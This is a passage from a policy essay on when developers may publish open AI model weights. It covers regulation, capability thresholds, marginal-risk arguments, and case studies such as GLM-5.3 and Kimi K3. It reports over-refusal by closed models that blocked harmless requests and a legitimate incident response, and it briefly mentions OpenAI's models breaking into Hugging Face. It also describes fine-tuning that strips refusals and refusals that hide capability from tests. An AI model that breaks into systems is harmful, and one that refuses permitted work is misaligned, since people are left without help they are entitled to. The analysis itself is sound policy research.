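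Z.AI publishes its own models, so it has an interest in how others judge open weights. Some of the framework suits that interest. It suggests that the question is often which release channel to use rather than whether to release a model, and it sets aside the risk of humans losing control of AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. But the framework also asks for lower thresholds and tests of altered models, which a developer trying to make release easy would be unlikely to ask for. These are recommendations, so their strictness will matter only if developers follow them.

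### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic (large-scale) risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), as *MAIAM* notes. Some open models are well above that threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token.

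The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies can meet the Act's duties for these models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. Tse and colleagues report that an open licence doesn't exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from having to:

- evaluate the model
- test it against attacks
- track and report serious incidents
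- maintain cybersecurity protections.

A developer can do the first two before it publishes the weights. The others are a poor fit for a published model, because the developer will hear about an incident only if somebody reports it, and cybersecurity can't protect weights that anyone can download.

People who modify a model can also take on duties. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider themselves if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a dangerous model might well count as such a change. But a person who uploads an altered model anonymously is unlikely to file incident reports, and Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

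California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is also binding. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets this law and the EU Code. This framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It commits OpenAI to safety measures that take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", but its section on those measures sets no separate rule for open weights.

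Some of its general rules would still be hard to meet for a published model. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. A developer that did the same with open weights couldn't publish a model based on an inconclusive test. OpenAI must also record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. It could do little if those conditions arose after it had published a model's weights.

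The document relies heavily on the developer hosting the model, as its approach to manipulation shows. OpenAI thinks the risk of people using a model for influence campaigns may be best handled by measures such as monitoring after deployment, rather than by testing beforehand. A developer who released the weights under that approach would lose the monitoring and have few test results to use instead.

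American federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers misuse risk in AI 800-1, but a developer can publish weights without following it. Tse and colleagues also cite a March 2026 NIST report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after release.

In China, the national standards committee TC260 recommends that model providers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. A list of prohibited uses guides well-meaning businesses but does not change what the model can do, and Tse and colleagues report that such restrictions often get lost when people upload altered versions.

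### A lower threshold or a harder test?

OpenAI uses the same capability threshold for open-weight models as for hosted ones, but tests open-weight models more aggressively. Tse and colleagues also want aggressive tests, but they say an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of "as-released" capability than a hosted model.

Suppose the threshold for hosted models is 50% on a set of 200 proxy tasks, and a regulator lowers it to 35% for open ones. A hypothetical model, C, never refuses. It scores 42% as released, and further training doesn't raise its score. The lower threshold would block its publication, while the original threshold, applied to the model without safeguards, would allow it.

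The verdicts are reversed for model A from the earlier example, whose refusals hid most of its knowledge. The table also shows model B's score after fine-tuning.

| Model | Score as released | Score without safeguards | 35% threshold, tested as released | 50% threshold, tested without safeguards | 35% threshold, tested without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.24% | 62% | Publish | Don't publish | Don't publish |
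| B | 0.4% | 25% | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| C | 42% | 42% | Don't publish | Publish | Don't publish |

Lowering the threshold further would not solve the problem with A. To block A and allow B, a threshold for the released versions would have to lie between 0.4% and 1.24%, a gap of one or two questions out of 200. A single run often wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two models.

Tse and colleagues probably don't intend anyone to use the lower threshold this way, since they ask for worst-case testing elsewhere. But their rule for lowering the threshold refers to the released model, so a developer that followed only that rule could publish A. They could make the framework clearer by stating that the lower threshold applies to the score without safeguards.

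There is still a good reason to lower the threshold after removing the safeguards, because nobody can take the weights back. The allowances from the earlier example, 8 points for later improvements and 7 for test error, lower a 50% threshold to 35%. C is below the dangerous level today but too close to it to release irreversibly. If C were behind an API, its provider could offer it now and add safeguards later if better tools pushed it towards 50%.

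The argument that open weights reach more kinds of attacker is harder to assess, because it depends on what a threshold measures. OpenAI's thresholds mark the point at which a model can help a novice build a weapon, and the number of people who download the model doesn't change that point. Tse and colleagues' thresholds mark an acceptable amount of expected harm, so the number of downloads matters a great deal, since more attempts mean more successes. Part of the difference between the two sets of thresholds therefore comes from what they measure.

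A stricter limit could also keep C's weights from the public for no benefit, if the expected improvements never arrive. The developer could reduce that loss by offering C through an API and reconsidering publication once it had better evidence about the size of such improvements in older models.

*MAIAM* proposes adjusting access instead of the threshold. It sorts models into three tiers and would not allow public downloads in the highest one. Within a tier, a model whose safeguards have proved removable gets the narrowest access, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. This would restrict A, but it could also restrict B, because B's refusals are just as easy to remove, even though B is too weak to do the harm once they are gone.

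## On what grounds have developers released weights, and do the grounds hold?

Company frameworks describe what a developer should show before it publishes a model's weights. Developers have given several reasons for releasing weights, and some of these don't depend on the model being unable to do harm. The table compares four cases.

| Release | Main ground | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
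| Gemma and Llama 3 (2024) | Refusal rates | Tests of the released versions | What altered copies can do |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Inability, plus small marginal risk | Malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking, compared with o3 | How far better tools and training could take it |
| Inkling (July 2026) | Marginal risk | Internal tests, four outside testers and a fine-tuning study | Whether existing open models are already too dangerous |
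| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Staged release and benefits to defenders | Two weeks of testing with selected security partners | What attackers do with the weights afterwards |

For gpt-oss, OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more than in its earlier releases, because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's fine-tuning method but did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights.

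Other developers may publish too little for outsiders to assess their grounds for release. Some of those that followed none of the practices Paskov and colleagues recommend may have had good reasons that they didn't publish.

### Refusal rates

In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI wrote that recent open-weight releases had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, citing Google's 2024 report on Gemma and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. OpenAI considered these refusal rates useful but saw a key flaw in that they describe only the released version of the model.

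Google released a newer model, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. A developer claims to have removed its safeguards within 90 minutes. If he did, the original model's refusal rate did not describe every available copy, even on the day of release.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on what testers ask, so a developer could make the same model look very cautious or not cautious at all by choosing a different test. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 98.5% on one public safety test, StrongREJECT, and 71.3% on the adversarial part of another, FORTRESS. But when the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through its API, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

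SaferAI's result suggests that GLM-5.2's refusals would do little to limit misuse, which is especially concerning because SaferAI also found the model only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. But the result makes the model easier to assess. If GLM-5.2 refuses nothing on these tasks, refusals can't be lowering its scores, as they lowered model A's. The released model's scores could still understate its potential ability if the testers gave it poor tools or if further training would improve it.

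### How a marginal risk argument works

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess a claim that a release adds little to existing risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They want the analyst to:

1. identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the defences that already exist
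4. give evidence of how much open models add to the risk
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the research available in 2024 was not good enough to measure marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The quantity of interest is a difference:

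marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A marginal risk argument can succeed where an inability argument fails. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 60% of a set of proxy tasks, and a new model scores 65% with its safeguards removed. Its developer can't make an inability argument. But if anyone can already download a model that scores 70%, an attacker has little reason to want the new one, and publishing it may add almost no risk.

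The answer changes if the 70% model is available only through an API with effective safeguards. Attackers can't use that model freely, so the new weights would give them a capability they didn't have. A developer therefore has to compare its model with the models attackers can get, which may be much less capable than the best existing model.

A new model can add marginal risk even if it scores the same as an older one. It might be cheaper to run, easier to retrain, or able to handle images and sound that the older model can't. The comparison also has to treat both models alike, but OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and not its open rivals.

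### Inkling

Thinking Machines based its case for releasing Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio, mainly on marginal risk. It said that neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small was among the most capable models, so the main issue was whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called evidence that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient". It also examined whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use.

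The company's internal tests covered three areas:

- **Dangerous subjects.** Testers checked what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
- **Misuse in general.** These tests included direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model acted through software tools.
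- **Text, images and audio.** Testers used harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes, in 17 languages.

In each area, the company found that the models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about self-harm. FAR.AI tested dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI's tests bear directly on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The company concluded from these tests, and from the fine-tuned copies that no longer refused, that release was unlikely to add material risk.

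Some of the published evidence supports that conclusion. In the model card's comparison, three existing open models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, beat Inkling on all three programming tests. On Terminal Bench 2.1, for example, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 82.7%. Programming skill overlaps a good deal with hacking skill, so an attacker who wanted an open model for hacking in July 2026 probably had better options. There is less evidence for audio, because the card gives no audio scores for other open models.

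Hardware limits who can run the model. The full version needs at least 2 terabytes of memory on graphics chips, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, which takes four to eight high-end Nvidia chips. Few individuals own that hardware, but they could rent it or use a company that hosts the model.

The argument seems reasonable for what it claims, but it takes the risk from earlier releases as given. GLM-5.2 had been public for a month when Inkling came out. Even if Z.AI should never have published GLM-5.2, its weights were already available, so releasing a weaker model would add little risk. Thinking Machines doesn't claim that Inkling is incapable of harm. It doesn't rely on the model's refusals either, and in the model card it advises businesses to supplement them with outside filters.

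The company published its longer explanation on 31 July, 16 days after it released the model. If outside experts had found a mistake in the explanation, it would have been too late to prevent the release.

### How small additions accumulate

Each release changes the baseline for the next. OpenAI has cautioned that releases that each look small can together reach a dangerous level. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the combined risk from a series of releases as well as the risk from each one.

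Suppose the best open-weight model scores 48% on the proxy tasks, and a model becomes dangerous at 60%. Five developers then release models one after another. Each developer will release a model only if it raises the best open score by no more than 5 points, and each model raises it by 3.

| Release | Best open score before | New score | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the original baseline |
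|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 51% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 51% | 54% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 54% | 57% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 57% | 60% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 60% | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five developers follow their policy, and the fourth release reaches the dangerous level. If they had measured their releases against the original 48%, only the first would have passed.

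The developers might not notice the increases. On a test of 200 tasks, chance can shift the difference between two scores near 50% by about 10 points, if the errors are independent. Each developer could honestly report that it had detected no improvement over existing models.

The argument also gets easier to make once earlier releases have done the damage. After the fifth release, a sixth developer with a 63% model could correctly say that its model adds nothing, and stopping that release wouldn't prevent much harm. Preventing the harm would have required stopping the fourth release, but comparing it with the third would not have given anyone a reason to do so.

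A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's biology threshold, would keep the standard from weakening, but it could block a release that would change nothing. Developers could use both kinds of test, requiring a model to add little risk and to stay below an absolute limit. If open models had already passed that limit, the developer would at least have to say so and justify releasing another.

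Real open models have improved in small steps too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Five open models from its data illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
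| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

No step is larger than 3.7 points, but the total is 9.4, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range around each score is about 9 to 11 points wide, so no single step is clearly distinguishable from zero. The index measures general ability rather than danger, so 9.4 points could mean a lot of extra risk in one domain and very little in another.

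### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.AI took a different approach with GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August. During that time it would test the model, strengthen its controls and let selected security partners use it in controlled environments.

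Z.AI delayed the release because the model was capable, so this is not an inability argument. A delay can reduce risk if the tests might persuade the developer not to publish, or if defenders use the time to repair flaws that the model can find. But the model is as capable after two weeks as before, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models and have set no date for lifting that requirement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this difference as temporary versus permanent guardrails.

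Z.AI has since published the weights, and its page for them, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. The page gives benchmark scores but not the findings from the two weeks of testing, so outsiders can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release. While the GLM-5.3 weights were still on hold, Z.AI published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The published scores don't show how good that model is at hacking, but a delay protects defenders less if a similar model is already available.

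The company's own scores make a marginal risk argument difficult. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Z.AI reports these results:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Public |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | Public |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | Closed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.0% | Closed |

GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3, which isn't a small step. Even if closed models were already better, their providers can block, monitor and ban people who misuse them. Another test, CyberGym, barely separates the models. GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% and even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%.

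GLM-5.3 also shows how much more capable an open-weight model can become with further training. According to Z.AI, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June and more than doubled its ExploitBench score within two months. On ExploitGym, another test of exploitation, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

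An assessment of GLM-5.2 in June based on its released score would have missed those 30 points. An outside group would have struggled to match Z.AI's training, which used many specially built practice environments, but a state or a well-funded company might have managed it, and the starting weights were free. The invented example in an earlier section allowed 8 points for later improvements, which looks far too low given this gain.

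Z.AI seems to have been surprised as well. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but wrote on its page that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A developer that can't predict the effects of its own post-training would have even more trouble predicting the effects of post-training by others.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot, another Chinese company, made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Four days before that date, two government testing bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom license.

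The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

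That result rules out arguing that the model is unable to attack such networks successfully, because an attacker can keep trying. Real networks might be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

An inability argument looked more plausible for well-defended software. The testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

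*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the zero as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. The zero is somewhat reassuring about Kimi K3, but the assessment was preliminary and limited, and the testers didn't report retraining the model for hacking. It is much less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored over 20 points higher on the same benchmark a few weeks later.

### How long can inability arguments last?

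Open models are only a few months behind closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a May 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Edwards and Emberson put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months, but the two figures cover different periods and models, so they don't show that the gap is growing.

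Britain's AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity by testing models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. On the networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

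CAISI (2026) reached similar figures for GLM-5.2. It found the model about as capable as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. Because the two governments' results agree, the short lag is unlikely to be due to one particular set of tests.

An inability argument for a leading open model may therefore fail within months of the first closed model reaching a dangerous level. OpenAI's August 2025 comparison of gpt-oss with o3 shows how quickly the evidence can go out of date. On the Epoch index, gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148.2. Its lead over o3 is well within the margin of error, and general ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but Moonshot could not have relied on a comparison with o3 to show that its model was safe.

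The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for hacking. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, so open models would match it between January and April 2027 if they took four to seven months to catch up. AISI cautions against this kind of projection. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had observed, and its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. The lag could grow if such jumps depend on something that developers of open models can't easily copy. AISI also tested only cyber abilities, so its figures give no lag for biology, where filtering the training data may help developers keep a model weak.

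The lag between closed and open models could be longer than four months, because open models may look stronger on tests than they are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that they can be "superficially quite strong" but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. But the lag between a closed model and the most dangerous version of an open one could be shorter than four months, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities, and GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can add.

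None of this affects small models far below the frontier. Their developers may be able to make sound inability arguments for years, provided they leave enough margin for better tools. But the models that attract the most attention and users are usually the leading ones, and the argument stops holding for those first.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter arguing that open weights help defenders and make AI more transparent. These arguments are about the benefits of release, so they can apply even to a model that is dangerous and adds to existing risk. A developer using them has to show that the benefits outweigh the harm.

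Open weights help people examine models. Tse and colleagues note that outside researchers can look for biases and check whether a model behaves as its developer claims, and that red teams can practise with the same tools as real attackers. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusal training came from this kind of work. Thinking Machines says that researchers would not understand how shallow refusals are if they had not been able to study open weights directly.

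A good example supports the argument that open weights help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping, Axios reported. The lack of refusals that worried SaferAI was useful here. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder other legitimate work. In the Inkling comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.1% on the harmless requests in FORTRESS, presumably because it blocked or refused many of them, while every other model scored at least 90%.

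Z.AI says its models have found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, in software that includes the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. These are the company's own figures, and it could have found the flaws without publishing any weights. Publishing weights helps defenders most when they can't send their code or data to an outside company, or when they need a tool that its provider can't change or withdraw.

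People who worry about open weights point out that attackers can use the same abilities. AISI found that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best cyber abilities may be available without the same safeguards. Discussing that finding in Import AI, Clark warned that the gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier is shrinking". In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch and warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

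Both men help run companies that sell access to closed models, so they have a commercial reason to be wary of free competitors. Z.AI and Thinking Machines have the opposite interest. The government tests are more useful here because neither institute sells models. The tests support part of each side's case, showing that open models can carry out serious attacks in a simulation but that the strongest closed models are still considerably better at it.

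Another argument against restrictions, made in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is that they may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. The paper cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Many governments can't train a leading model, so open weights are one of the few ways for them to run a capable one themselves. Without open weights, the paper argues, some users would turn to foreign providers or unofficial copies that nobody oversees.

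This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It comes largely from chip restrictions, which smugglers have evaded, and from a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what would happen if a developer declined to publish one dangerous model. Users who wanted an ordinary assistant could download a weaker model, and only those who needed the dangerous ability would have to look elsewhere.

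Much of the dispute is about whether defenders need public weights or only access to the model. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, first to vetted defenders and then to the public with monitoring, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. It thinks that letting customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers gives them most of the benefits of openness, while the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such a service, but the argument holds for many uses.

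The case for vetted access is weaker in an emergency. Hugging Face needed help responding to a break-in while American providers' safeguards were blocking its requests, and vetted access would have solved this only if a provider had already approved the company. A small software project or a hospital in a country without its own AI companies might wait much longer for approval, if it knew to apply.

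AISI's gap of four to seven months between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models a chance to find flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models. Z.AI's two-week delay adds about an eighth to a four-month gap. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it, and an attacker with a private copy of the model can keep looking for systems without the repair.
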